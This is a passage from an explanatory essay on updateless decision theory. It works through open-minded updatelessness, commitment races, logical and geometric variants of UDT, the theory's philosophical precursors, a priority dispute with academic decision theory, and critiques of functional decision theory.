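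The critic also points out that an agent with a good prior can allow for how little it knows at the start by favouring policies that defer to its later, better beliefs. Demski accepts this in principle. But to weigh every way those later beliefs might turn out, the prior would have to contain them all, and they may be as large as the prior itself.

Demski's most persuasive argument is about an AI whose designers want it to use the human prior. They have narrowed this prior down to two candidates, and the AI will be able to find out which is correct. If acting on a 50-50 mixture of the two could be catastrophic by the standard of the correct one, even the critic agrees that the designers will want the AI to find the answer and use it. Demski argues that people are in a similar position because they are still working out which prior they endorse. This is a good case for allowing some revision,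 but Demski leaves open which revisions to allow.

### Possibilities that never occurred to the agent

A prior can also omit a hypothesis because the agent has never thought of it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either swerve or dare. One driver is a predictor, who perfectly forecasts the policy of the other driver, Alice, and moves first, making his best reply to it. Alice sees his move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

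If Alice's policy is to swerve whenever the predictor dares, he dares. If her policy is to dare regardless, he swerves. Always daring is therefore best, as long as every predictor responds to her policy. But suppose that some predictors are crazy and dare whatever her policy is, and let p be the prior probability of meeting one:

Always dare: p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p

Swerve if he dares: −1

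Swerving is better when p exceeds 1/10.

Suppose that Alice settled on always daring before she had thought of crazy predictors. The predictor dares, and the possibility occurs to her. A "closed-minded" updateless agent keeps to its plan. An "open-minded" one works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of all the possibilities it is now aware of, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior. If Alice decides that she should have given the two types equal probability, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

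Alice has replaced her prior, but she has not updated on the predictor's move. If she decides that p should have been 0.05, the policy of always daring is worth −0.5 and she dares, even though she has just seen the predictor dare. A Bayesian agent would swerve, because it would otherwise be certain to crash.

Open-mindedness can make Alice exploitable. A normal predictor who knows that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors can make her think of them by daring. She then swerves and gets −1 against an opponent who would otherwise have swerved. Macé and colleagues also define a version that revises its policy only when doing so cannot make it exploitable in this way. In this game, that version has to keep daring, which is worth −5 under Alice's revised prior. They choose optimality under the revised prior over unexploitability, since no rule can always have both.

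They do not say how to set the revised prior. One proposal in the philosophical literature, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. Someone who thought rain twice as likely as snow would still think so after realizing that hail was also possible. Critics answer that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones, so this can't be a general rule.

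### Racing to commit

Alice's opponent predicts her, but she does not predict him. If both drivers can learn about each other, each gains by visibly committing first, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A driver who waits to see what the other does gives the other a reason to be aggressive.

Suppose that both drivers have Alice's payoffs, and that each believes with probability x that the other will back down. Committing to dare is then worth −10(1 − x). With x = 0.95 this is −0.5, better than the −1 from waiting and giving way. If both drivers start with this prior, both commit immediately and get −10. More thought might have corrected x, but thinking about an opponent is also a way of learning about it, and an opponent that foresees the result can exploit it. The prior may therefore favor committing before thinking any further, which is how a commitment race begins.

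Yudkowsky objected that no rational agent should be afraid of information, since an updateless policy already settles how to respond to anything the agent might learn. Soto agreed and conceded that he had caricatured updateless agents as "scared". In his restatement, the agent has to decide in advance, using only its prior, which of its actions will depend on which information. Making more of its actions depend on information helps it respond well to what others do, but also gives them more ways to exploit it. Agents with different priors will balance these effects differently, and nothing ensures that their policies will be compatible.

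Another reader doubted that updateless agents could race, because each is a deterministic algorithm that only discovers what its decision was always going to be. On this view, it makes no difference who finishes first. Soto replied that neither agent knows the outcome beforehand. While still calculating, each may believe that its output influences the other's, which is enough to make early commitment attractive.

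A more constructive reply is to make bullying leave the bully worse off. The drivers could agree to let a shared coin decide who swerves, which gives each an average of −0.5. If one of them refuses and commits to daring, the other can dare with a probability slightly above 5%. The bully's average then falls below the −0.5 he would have got by agreeing. Punishing him lowers the other driver's average by about 0.45 compared with always swerving. Soto thinks that such schemes may work well in practice, but they assume that the players have similar ideas of a fair agreement, and players whose ideas differ might punish each other.

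Soto was disputing a claim he had heard in discussions of advanced AI, that superintelligent systems will avoid such conflicts by being updateless. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most of them would converge on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

### Partial updatelessness

An agent can be updateless about some things and not others. If it might learn three facts, it can commit to disregarding any combination of them, from none to all three, which gives eight options. Soto notes that these options form a lattice. They can't all be ranked on a single scale, because an agent that disregards only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that disregards only the second.

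He doubts that any general rule identifies the best option. An agent that ignores everything it learns never needs to commit itself in advance, but it must keep acting on whatever it believed when it fixed its prior, perhaps after three seconds of thought. An agent that updates on everything can be exploited. An agent also can't learn all the facts and then decide which to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

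Soto regards open-mindedness as one of these compromises and doesn't think it removes the trade-off. A defender replied that if an open-minded agent knows of a specific way in which staying open-minded would hurt it, the theory can recommend closing its mind. If it knows of none, assuming there is one would be arbitrary. This is a fair defence of open-mindedness as a standard for judging policies, but it is less useful to an agent already in a race, which has to judge whether it is safe to look for reasons to close its mind.

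### When the coin is a digit of pi

Suppose that Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. It announces that the digit is odd and asks for $100. If the digit had been even, it would have paid $10,000 to an agent that it expected to pay on odd. (To show that it isn't cheating, Omega can base the position of the digit on a random number that the agent chose before it heard of the game.)

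UDT1.1 doesn't update on what it observes, but it does use what it calculates, so its choice here depends on its computing power. In Dai's version with a coin, the 50/50 odds were weights on two world programs, and the utility function fixed them permanently. With pi there is one world program, which calculates the digit, and the mathematical intuition module, M, handles any uncertainty about the result. Let m be the probability that M gives to "even". As before, UDT1.1 pays if m exceeds 1/101. If it can't calculate the digit and M gives odd and even equal probability, m is 0.5 and the agent pays. Omega's announcement doesn't change this, because the announcement is only an input. If M can work out the digit while the agent is comparing policies, m is zero and the agent refuses.

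An agent that expects offers like this one has a reason not to calculate the digit, even though the answer might be useful elsewhere. One reader of Soto's post recommended drawing the line between calculation and observation, as UDT1.1 does. The reader argued that an agent that always updates on its calculations never has a reason to avoid thinking, so commitment races should end sensibly, and that it loses only in logical muggings, which are probably rare. Soto replied that the boundary is unclear, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued about logical and empirical truths in general. Soto added that an agent that gives up the advantage of early logical commitments can't be sure its rivals will do the same. The reader was willing to accept some losses in return for a much less messy theory.

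Extending updatelessness to logic has proved difficult. The agent would have to judge policies by mathematical beliefs it has since improved on, and someone would have to decide how old those beliefs should be. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a construction that fails because it makes the agent updateless about which logical theory is true, when the aim was to make it updateless about the results of computations. Soto and Demski built a framework on logical induction and found that what the agent should update on remains a free parameter.

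### A predictor that the agent can simulate

UDT1.1 can also fail in Newcomb's problem, which it was supposed to solve, if the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Slepnev (cousin_it) described this case, called "agent simulates predictor", in the comments under his *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010).

The predictor is too weak to run the agent's program, but it can reason about what the program will do. Dai spelled out this reasoning in a 2023 comment. The agent uses UDT1.1 and can easily simulate the predictor to learn its forecast. Taking both boxes then looks better, whatever the forecast is. The predictor therefore forecasts that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the large one empty. The agent takes both and gets $1,000.

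Choosing a whole policy doesn't help, because the agent makes no observation that its answer could depend on. The updating happens inside M, which treats the contents of the large box as settled once it has calculated the forecast, as a CDT agent does. Taking both boxes then looks better by $1,000. A person who could not simulate the predictor would take one box and leave with $1,000,000.

The proof-searching agents have the same problem. Slepnev explained that they find no proof that taking one box leads to a favourable forecast, because they don't know that they will use only a small part of their computing power in the search. He added that they have no concept of "stop thinking".

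Nesov objected that the problem is unfair because the forecast does not depend on what the agent decides. On this view, the predictor might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it, and the agent should not be blamed for losing. Dai disagreed, since the predictor reaches its forecast by reasoning about the agent and would have reached a different one about a different agent. Dai's argument is stronger, because a predictor that works from general facts about the agent's design is more realistic than one that runs an exact copy. An agent that ranked its policies before simulating anything would take one box. Dai calls this kind of logical updatelessness the "seemingly obvious" lesson, but he considers achieving it without causing other trouble an open problem.

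### Bargaining between hypotheses

Criticism of UDT and attempts to repair it continued in 2025. *Updateless Decision Theory* lists two posts by Cole Wyeth, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* from March and *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* from July. In November, Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) proposed a concrete replacement for the fixed prior.

His example is an AI that has to learn what humans value. Before switching it on, its designers think it equally likely that humans value rainbows and that they value puppies. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI will find out which is true within seconds. If the utility under each hypothesis depends only on the world in which that hypothesis is true, making whatever humans turn out to value has an expected utility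 of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows has an expected utility of only 50, so UDT chooses the first policy and behaves as if it had learned what humans value.

But a hypothesis may also value what happens in worlds where it is false. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours", a name he credits to Diffractor. If both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, the figures become:

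| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what humans do not value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now always makes rainbows, even after it has learned that humans value puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do. For each policy, it calculates how much each hypothesis would gain over this fallback, and it picks the policy with the highest product of gains. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. Here the fallback gives 100 to the rainbow hypothesis and 90 to the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows changes these by +100 and −90, so the product is negative. No policy has a product above the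 fallback's zero, so the AI can keep making what humans value. If both hypotheses could gain from an exchange, the AI would make it.

The result still maximises expected utility under some fixed prior, though not under the agent's actual prior. In this example, raising the probability of the puppy hypothesis from 50% to 10/19 (about 52.6%) makes the AI indifferent between the fallback and always making rainbows. Demski calls the adjusted probabilities a fair prior. They ensure that no hypothesis does worse than it would with an updating agent.

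He acknowledges a serious weakness. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that any gain under one is a loss under the other, no policy has a product above zero. Geometric UDT is then indifferent between the fallback and policies that would do better under every other hypothesis. In a very broad set of hypotheses, such as machine learning tends to produce, every hypothesis may have an opposite. A commenter found another fault. The product of two losses is positive, so the rule has to explicitly exclude policies that do worse than the fallback under two hypotheses.

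Another reader thought that UDT had been right in the first place, because if both hypotheses give both worlds equal weight, it doesn't matter which world is actual, and rainbows are the better choice. Demski replied that the designers don't value a mixture of rainbows and puppies, but only one of them, and they don't know which. Geometric UDT protects them in either case. The disagreement is over whether an agent should always maximise its own best estimate of expected utility, or may accept less in exchange for a guarantee.

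The proposal also needs a rule for what counts as a single hypothesis. If the two sides of Omega's coin belong to one hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 for that hypothesis, and the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 for one and loses $100 for the other, so the product is negative and the agent refuses. Demski had raised this difficulty in 2024, noting that the branch that benefits from the mugging has nothing to offer the branch that pays. He suggested that the two might agree to the payment as part of a larger bargain.

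## The philosophical ideas the theory builds on

Whether an agent should keep, revise or bargain over its prior depends partly on what the prior's probabilities mean, and Dai interpreted them in an unusual way. He also took positions on what an agent is, what a universe is, and why an agent should keep to a policy it would no longer choose. Philosophers and scientists had worked on most of these ideas before him. The algorithm can run without some of them, but the arguments for adopting it often rely on them.

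### An agent as a computation

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in his *Scientific American* column that people who reason alike should cooperate even if they can't communicate. He called this superrationality. To test it, he sent twenty friends a prisoner's dilemma. Each friend made a single choice, which applied in a pairing with each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, the players got $3 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing.

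Hofstadter reasoned that the problem looked the same to everyone, so if reasoning determined the answer, everyone would reach the same one. Each player would get 19 × 3 = $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected, so he concluded that everyone should cooperate. But fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got 6 × 5 + 13 × 1 = $43 and each cooperator got 5 × 3 = $15. A defector who had cooperated instead would have got $18.

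Hofstadter's argument depends on the premise that everyone involved reasons the same way, which was false of his friends. UDT relies instead on the fact that the agent's program, S, always returns the same output for the same input, whether or not S is rational. This also covers a predictor that runs the agent's code, even if the predictor doesn't share the agent's aims or face the same choice.

Another of Hofstadter's puzzles anticipates Dai's problem of the two copies. A trillionaire writes to twenty people and promises a billion dollars to whoever replies, if exactly one of them does. If all twenty reason to the same definite answer, nobody wins. Hofstadter's solution is for each person to reply with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one reply about 38% of the time. A deterministic S has the same problem because twenty copies with identical inputs return identical outputs. The copies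 can use Hofstadter's solution only if each one's input includes its own random string.

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, asked in *Good and Real* (2006) how choice can make sense in a deterministic universe, where an agent's act is settled before the agent exists. He argued that an agent can reasonably act for the sake of something its act doesn't cause, as long as that thing would be the case if the agent acted that way. He therefore favored taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, even when both boxes are transparent.

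Drescher also saw that such reasoning easily goes wrong. Suppose a man beside a busy road reliably crosses only when it is safe. If he asks what would happen if he crossed now, he may infer from his habit that the road would be clear and crossing safe. To imagine crossing despite the traffic, he may have to suppose that cosmic rays have disrupted his brain. This is an informal version of the problem proof-searching agents have in reasoning about outputs they will never return.

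Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) gives the idea a formula. Let C be the output of the abstract computation that the agent runs. In the causal diagram, arrows lead from C to every physical process that runs this computation, including a predictor's simulation. The value of an act is then

TDT(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(C = a), x) · U(o, a)

CDT models a choice as an intervention on a single physical act, whereas TDT models it as an intervention on the computation behind the act. A TDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. But TDT's formula still conditions on the observation x. In counterfactual mugging, this sets the probability of heads to zero, so the agent refuses to pay. Dai's rule drops this conditioning and uses a mathematical intuition module, M, to work out what depends on the computation's output.

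UDT1's formula would still work if M represented ordinary correlations between physical events instead of logical relations between programs. The result would be an updateless form of EDT. MacDermott and colleagues found that this theory gives the same answers as functional decision theory in all three of their test problems, so the algorithmic view is not needed for the best-known verdicts. The two theories may give different answers in cases like the chewing-gum problem.

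Dai also adopted the algorithmic view because he saw no other way to make decision theory well defined. An AI that knows its source code S can define the consequences of an act Y as whatever follows from the statement "S returns Y". Even a superintelligent AI could not know every detail of itself as a physical object, so Dai doubted that a physical definition was possible. But humans don't know their own source code, and he admitted that he did not know how to apply the theory to them. He regarded this as some reason to doubt the algorithmic view.

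Critics answer that a decision can be a vaguely defined physical event, and that an agent can still ask what to expect if its brain goes through that event. They also doubt that success in a twin prisoner's dilemma is evidence for the algorithmic view. Suppose a woman regards everyone with her genes as one agent. By her standard, identical twins who both cooperate do better than twins who both defect, but this gives nobody a reason to adopt her standard. Defenders reply that genes don't make twins choose alike, whereas identical code with identical inputs guarantees identical outputs. That answers the analogy for exact copies, but nobody has settled how similar two different programs must be for their choices to count as one.

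### A universe as a mathematical structure

The physicist Max Tegmark distinguishes four levels of parallel universe. The first contains regions too far away for their light to have reached Earth, the second contains regions with different physical constants, and the third consists of the branches of quantum mechanics. At the fourth, called Level IV, every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically, so the observable universe is one of these structures.

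Dai has said that Tegmark's hypothesis strongly influenced him. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* he suggests that a general decision theory should treat Level IV as its default setting. One reason is that nobody can rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically. Another is that an agent might care about the structures themselves, whether or not they exist physically.

An AI in this setting would have preferences over combinations of sentences in a formal set theory. Dai writes that it would try to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. For example, the truth of the mathematical statement "the world program ends with a balance of $10,100" depends on what S returns, while whether 7 is prime does not.

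Level IV makes it easier to see why someone would pay Omega. If only one world is real and the coin landed tails, the agent gets nothing for the $100. But if every mathematical structure is real, an agent who pays loses $100 in one structure and gains $10,000 in another. Nesov ruled out this argument for quantum branches by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, but Level IV also contains structures in which it lands the other way.

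The algorithm doesn't require any of these ideas, only a description of the possibilities that shows where the agent's output matters. In Dai's mugging example, S evaluates two world programs in the same way whether both are real or one is only hypothetical. MacDermott and colleagues compare updateless policies without using programs.

Making Level IV the default also means that an agent must decide how to weight infinitely many worlds, a problem the short examples avoid. It cannot weight them all equally, because equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity. For computable worlds, a common method is to give a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, using a code in which no program is the beginning of another. A program that is ten bits longer then gets 1/1,024 of the weight. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and Dai proposes no weighting for structures that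 no program can compute.

### Probability as a measure of caring

Dai considered what such weights could mean in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, posted in December 2009. He discussed four interpretations:

- Only one possible world is real, and a probability measures the agent's belief that a given world is the real one.
- All possible worlds are real, and a probability measures the agent's belief about which of them it is in.
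- Some worlds are more real than others, and a probability measures how real a world is.
- All possible worlds are real, and a probability measures how much the agent cares about a world.

Under each interpretation, the agent's initial weights need an explanation, but an agent that has observed nothing has no information from which to derive them. The 2⁻ᴸ rule doesn't resolve this, because the weights it gives depend on the choice of programming language. Dai thought that arbitrariness might be less of a problem under the fourth interpretation, because people generally accept that values can be arbitrary in a way that beliefs should not be.

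UDT fits this interpretation well because its prior is already part of its utility function. In the simple case where preferences over different worlds add up, only the product of a world's weight and the utility of what happens there affects the decision. Consider two agents in Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging. The first gives heads and tails equal weight and values a dollar equally in both worlds, so the policy of paying is worth 4,950 to it, as before. The second gives heads a weight of only 0.1 but values a dollar there nine times as much, so for this agent the policy is worth

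0.1 × 9 × 10,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 8,910

The second total is exactly 1.8 times the first for every policy, so the two agents always make the same choices. An observer who saw only those choices could not tell how much of either agent's weighting was belief and how much was concern.

So the algorithm returns the same outputs whichever interpretation is correct, but the interpretation matters for explaining why the weights never change. If the weights represent beliefs, an agent that has seen the coin land tails seems to be making a mistake when it still gives heads a weight of 0.5. If they represent how much the agent cares about each world, seeing tails is no reason to change them, just as learning that you live in France is no reason to stop caring about people in Spain. This explanation is coherent, but it will persuade only someone who already cares about worlds in which the coin fell differently.

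Dai's approach also removes a type of probability that philosophers disagree about. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. Some philosophers think that on waking she should give tails a probability of 1/2, and others think 2/3. The dispute is partly about the probability that this is her first waking.

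A UDT agent needs no such probability. Suppose that at every waking Beauty may pay c dollars for a ticket that returns $1 if the coin landed tails. The policy of buying is worth

0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × 2(1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c

so she buys whenever the price is below 2/3 of a dollar. If only one ticket counts no matter how often she wakes, the policy is worth

0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × (1 − c) = 0.5 − c

and she buys below 50 cents. She bets like someone with a probability of 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, though her weights on heads and tails are equal in both. Stuart Armstrong later developed this approach as anthropic decision theory.

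One drawback of UDT is that it can't represent a common form of self-interest. Suppose a woman is about to step into a copying machine, and copy 1 will get to choose between taking $10 and having $15 sent to copy 2. Beforehand, she cares equally about both copies, so she prefers the $15. Once she learns that she is copy 1, she may well want the $10, because copy 2 now seems to be someone else. A preference that changes in this way, depending on who or where one turns out to be, is called indexical.

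UDT's utility function assigns a number to a complete history, so its preferences do not change when the agent discovers which copy it is. These preferences could favour copy 1, but then copy 2 would also have to favour copy 1. Dai acknowledges that humans seem to have indexical values and that UDT avoids the difficulty by assuming agents have none. He considers how to handle such values a major open problem, because an agent that can modify itself has an incentive to remove them.

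### Keeping to a plan

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a driver whose car breaks down in the desert at night. A stranger stops, and the driver promises a large reward for a lift home. The driver cannot pay until they arrive, and he cannot lie convincingly. If he is purely self-interested, he will have no reason to pay once he is home. The stranger can tell this and drives away.

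LessWrong users call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose that the reward is $1,000, that being rescued is worth $1,000,000, and that the stranger reads people correctly 99% of the time. The two policies are worth

Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 989,010

Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

A CDT agent that has arrived refuses to pay, because paying cannot affect a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows it has been rescued. A UDT agent pays. Parfit thought that, under the self-interest theory, it could be rational to become the kind of person who pays, even though the payment itself would be irrational.

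David Gauthier rejected that separation. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. By 1994 he had narrowed the claim, so that a person should carry out a plan only if she still expects to do better than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test, because paying $1,000 is better than remaining in the desert. Paying Omega $100 seems to fail it, because the coin has landed tails and an agent with no such policy would have kept its money. UDT still requires the payment, so it demands more than Gauthier's later view does.

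Edward McClennen gave the idea its standard name, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The story of Ulysses illustrates the alternatives. He wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer onto the rocks. A naive chooser plans to sail past, then steers onto the rocks when he hears the song. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser stays on course without being tied, because that was his plan.

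These distinctions complicate the charge that the older decision theories are dynamically inconsistent. Sylvester Kollin (SMK), a co-author of *Open-minded updatelessness*, points out in *All of SMK's Comments + Replies* that a sophisticated chooser refuses to pay Omega but is still dynamically consistent in the philosophers' sense, because it never adopts a plan that it will abandon. Dai replied that before the toss such an agent would still turn itself into one that pays, if it could. He suggested calling the property this agent lacks "self-endorsement". Kollin answered that philosophers had discussed a similar property, called self-recommendation, since at least 1982.

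Resolute choice raises the question of which moment should count in judging whether a choice is rational. Bermúdez argues in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* (2010) that making room for commitment creates a conflict between two jobs of decision theory, assessing choices and guiding action. The philosopher Adam Elga has objected more directly that an earlier plan is not in itself a reason to act. If two people have the same beliefs and desires, it is hard to see why an earlier plan should require only one of them to make a sacrifice.

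This objection does not apply to UDT, which does not rely on any plan the agent actually made. In counterfactual mugging, the agent had never heard of the game before the toss. It pays because paying would have been the better policy under its prior. A UDT program also needs no willpower, since it calculates the best policy and returns the output it specifies. But without an actual plan, anyone justifying the payment has to explain why a judgement that nobody made at the time should have authority now.

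For an AI, this judgement may have been its creator's. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed the rule "do what my creator would want me to do", which another reader called "pass the buck" decision theory. The AI imagines that its creator had time to fill in a table with the best output for every input, and then looks up the input it has received. It pays Omega because paying was a good bet when the creator wrote the code.

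People have no designer of this kind, but they have earlier selves, and *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* recasts the disputed recommendations as a way of cooperating with one's past self. On this account, the reason to pay comes from outside decision theory, much as loyalty to a friend would. The advice stays the same, but it may seem less strange to people who find it absurd as a theory of rational choice.

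### Cohesive decision theory

Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory is the academic theory closest to UDT's choice of a policy. Meacham defines a decision problem as an agent's current degrees of belief, its utilities and the acts available to it. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns one available act to every decision problem. Under cohesive decision theory, the agent should follow the comprehensive strategy that is best according to its initial beliefs. A comprehensive strategy plays the same role as a policy in Dai's UDT1.1, but its input is a decision problem rather than a string of bits.

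The theory is part of a debate about agents that can't bind themselves to future choices. In one case, which Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple and gives her 1/2 unit of utility, the second gives her 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which costs her 10 units.

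Taking any one piece makes Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, and doesn't change whether she takes infinitely many. If she follows CDT or EDT, she therefore takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Taking the first ten pieces and refusing the rest would give her 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.999.

Meacham distinguishes two senses of binding. If Eve has an extra option that commits her to stopping after ten pieces, CDT and EDT both allow her to take it. Willpower alone does not help, because a plan to refuse a piece that her theory requires her to take is a plan to violate the theory. Cohesive decision theory changes the decision rule, so she can stop without the extra option.

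UDT1.1 avoids the disaster in the same way, but it needs an amendment. It selects the policy with the highest expected utility, and here there is none, because taking eleven pieces is better than taking ten, and taking twelve is better still. Meacham deals with similar cases by allowing any option within a tiny fixed margin of the upper limit.

A betting example, which Meacham credits to Frank Arntzenius, shows how an evidential theory changes when it evaluates strategies. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether the bet will win.

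An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox. If it hears that it will win, it prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if it hears that it will lose, it prefers losing $1 to losing $2. Its expected loss over the ten games is $7. A CDT agent ignores the predictor because the announcement has no effect on the game. It bets on the Yankees, for an expected gain of $7.

Now let an evidential agent compare strategies before it hears any announcement. Strategies that switch teams according to the announcement would sometimes make a correct announcement impossible, and the rules of the game exclude them. That leaves

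Always bet on the Yankees: 10 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = 7

Always bet on the Red Sox: 10 × (0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1) = −7

The agent bets on the Yankees. The example is a useful addition to counterfactual mugging because it shows updating costing an EDT agent money without asking the agent to pay a stranger or appealing to worlds that don't exist.

### The dispute over priority

Dai once wrote on LessWrong that he found it curious that academics had neither adopted nor rediscovered his ideas, and he wondered how large academia's blind spots were. SMK replied that UDT was not a sufficiently rigorous proposal and that no published paper set it out. He also doubted that it was clearly different from McClennen's resolute choice and Meacham's cohesive decision theory. Another participant, whom SMK calls Sami, asked instead how large LessWrong's blind spots were, since the academic counterparts dated back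 to the early 1990s and appeared in a standard reference work.

Daniel Kokotajlo described cohesive decision theory as "basically original UDT." According to SMK's page, Dai said the theory seems equivalent to updateless EDT or CDT, depending on which version of expected utility it uses. He had come across Meacham's paper before but forgotten it. Someone replying to Kokotajlo added that the theory lacks UDT's view of the agent as an algorithm.

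In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, a causal version of cohesive decision theory defects, as updateless CDT does, while UDT can cooperate. Whether cohesive decision theory agrees with UDT therefore depends on the version and the problem, so calling it "basically original UDT" is too strong.

Dai accepted that the separate components had academic counterparts, but said that nobody seemed to have combined them in one theory before he did. He added that others on LessWrong had already been discussing both, and that his contribution was to put them together explicitly. SMK thought an equivalent theory could be assembled from Meacham's work and a 2012 version of CDT by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Dai skimmed Spohn's paper and did not find the algorithmic view in it, though he was willing to take SMK's word.

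McClennen proposed following a plan that one would not choose afresh almost two decades before Dai. His doctrine of resolute choice is looser, however. As SMK described it, it requires a stable ranking of plans but does not require the agent to maximise expected utility under its prior. Meacham's cohesive decision theory does. A draft of Meacham's paper is dated 20 May 2009, almost three months before Dai's post, and the final version appeared in 2010. These dates don't settle who had the idea first, because Dai later described a mailing-list message from March 2006 as an early form of UDT. Neither seems to have taken the idea from the other.

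SMK's proposed combination shows that philosophers had the ideas needed for a theory like UDT, but he described it long after Dai had developed UDT. The evidence better supports crediting Dai with the combination than with updatelessness itself, which affects how to classify his contribution.

Academic philosophers have examined functional decision theory, a close relative of the combined theory. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on it for a philosophy journal and later published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because serious problems remained after an earlier round of changes. He published the report partly to explain why the theory has struggled to gain acceptance among philosophers, which he treats as a separate question from whether it is wrong.

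## Whether a rational agent should be updateless

Two people can agree that in counterfactual mugging the policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss and that paying now costs $100, yet disagree about which figure should decide whether to pay. A programmer can use UDT1.1 to build an agent that pays, but that does not settle whether the agent is right to pay.

Most of the academic criticism targets functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) defines an FDT agent as one that asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, whereas a CDT agent asks which physical act would. FDT relies on subjunctive dependence, a relation between two systems that compute the same function. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*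 (2025) illustrates this with someone who predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. Neither causes the other's answer, but both answers depend on addition. Similarly, the agent and the predictor in Newcomb's problem both depend on the agent's decision function.

Under FDT, an agent should therefore disregard what it has observed when it ranks its options, and treat its choice as the output of a function that may run in several places. Objections to disregarding observations apply fully to UDT, but objections to the shared function apply only if UDT's mathematical intuition module, M, accounts for logical relations between programs, as Dai intended.

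### The best policy by the agent's own prior

Demski defines the claim that UDT agents do better precisely, as meaning that they get the highest expected utility according to their own prior. This is easy to verify for a single agent in a problem with known probabilities, because UDT1.1 compares all the available policies and picks the one that scores highest. But this definition makes the claim almost trivially true, and a critic can accept it while denying that an agent should still use its prior once it knows more.

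The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the prior is an absurd standard. His example is a woman who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He says that going by her prior would mean choosing avocado. Demski answered that the prior ranks policies, and "choose whichever you prefer" is one of them. Suppose her prior probability of preferring avocado was 0.7, and only the sandwich she prefers is worth anything to her. Always choosing avocado then has an expected value of 0.7 of a good sandwich, and choosing whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected value of one. A UDT agent would therefore eat the hummus, so the objection fails.

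UDT and updating part ways only when the response to one observation affects what happens after another. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, show that this can happen without Omega. In their card game, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability, p, that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants p to be low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If b is his real degree of belief that the card is high, his expected loss is

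b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²

This is lowest when p = b, so Bob does best by reporting what he believes. He understands how Alice thinks, but he is in the next room and cannot read her face. Alice has four policies:

| Alice's policy | Bob's p if the card is low | Bob's p if the card is high | Alice's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only a low card | 0 | 1 | $0.50 |
| Show only a high card | 0 | 1 | $0.50 |
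| Show either card | 0 | 1 | $0.50 |
| Never show a card | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.25 |

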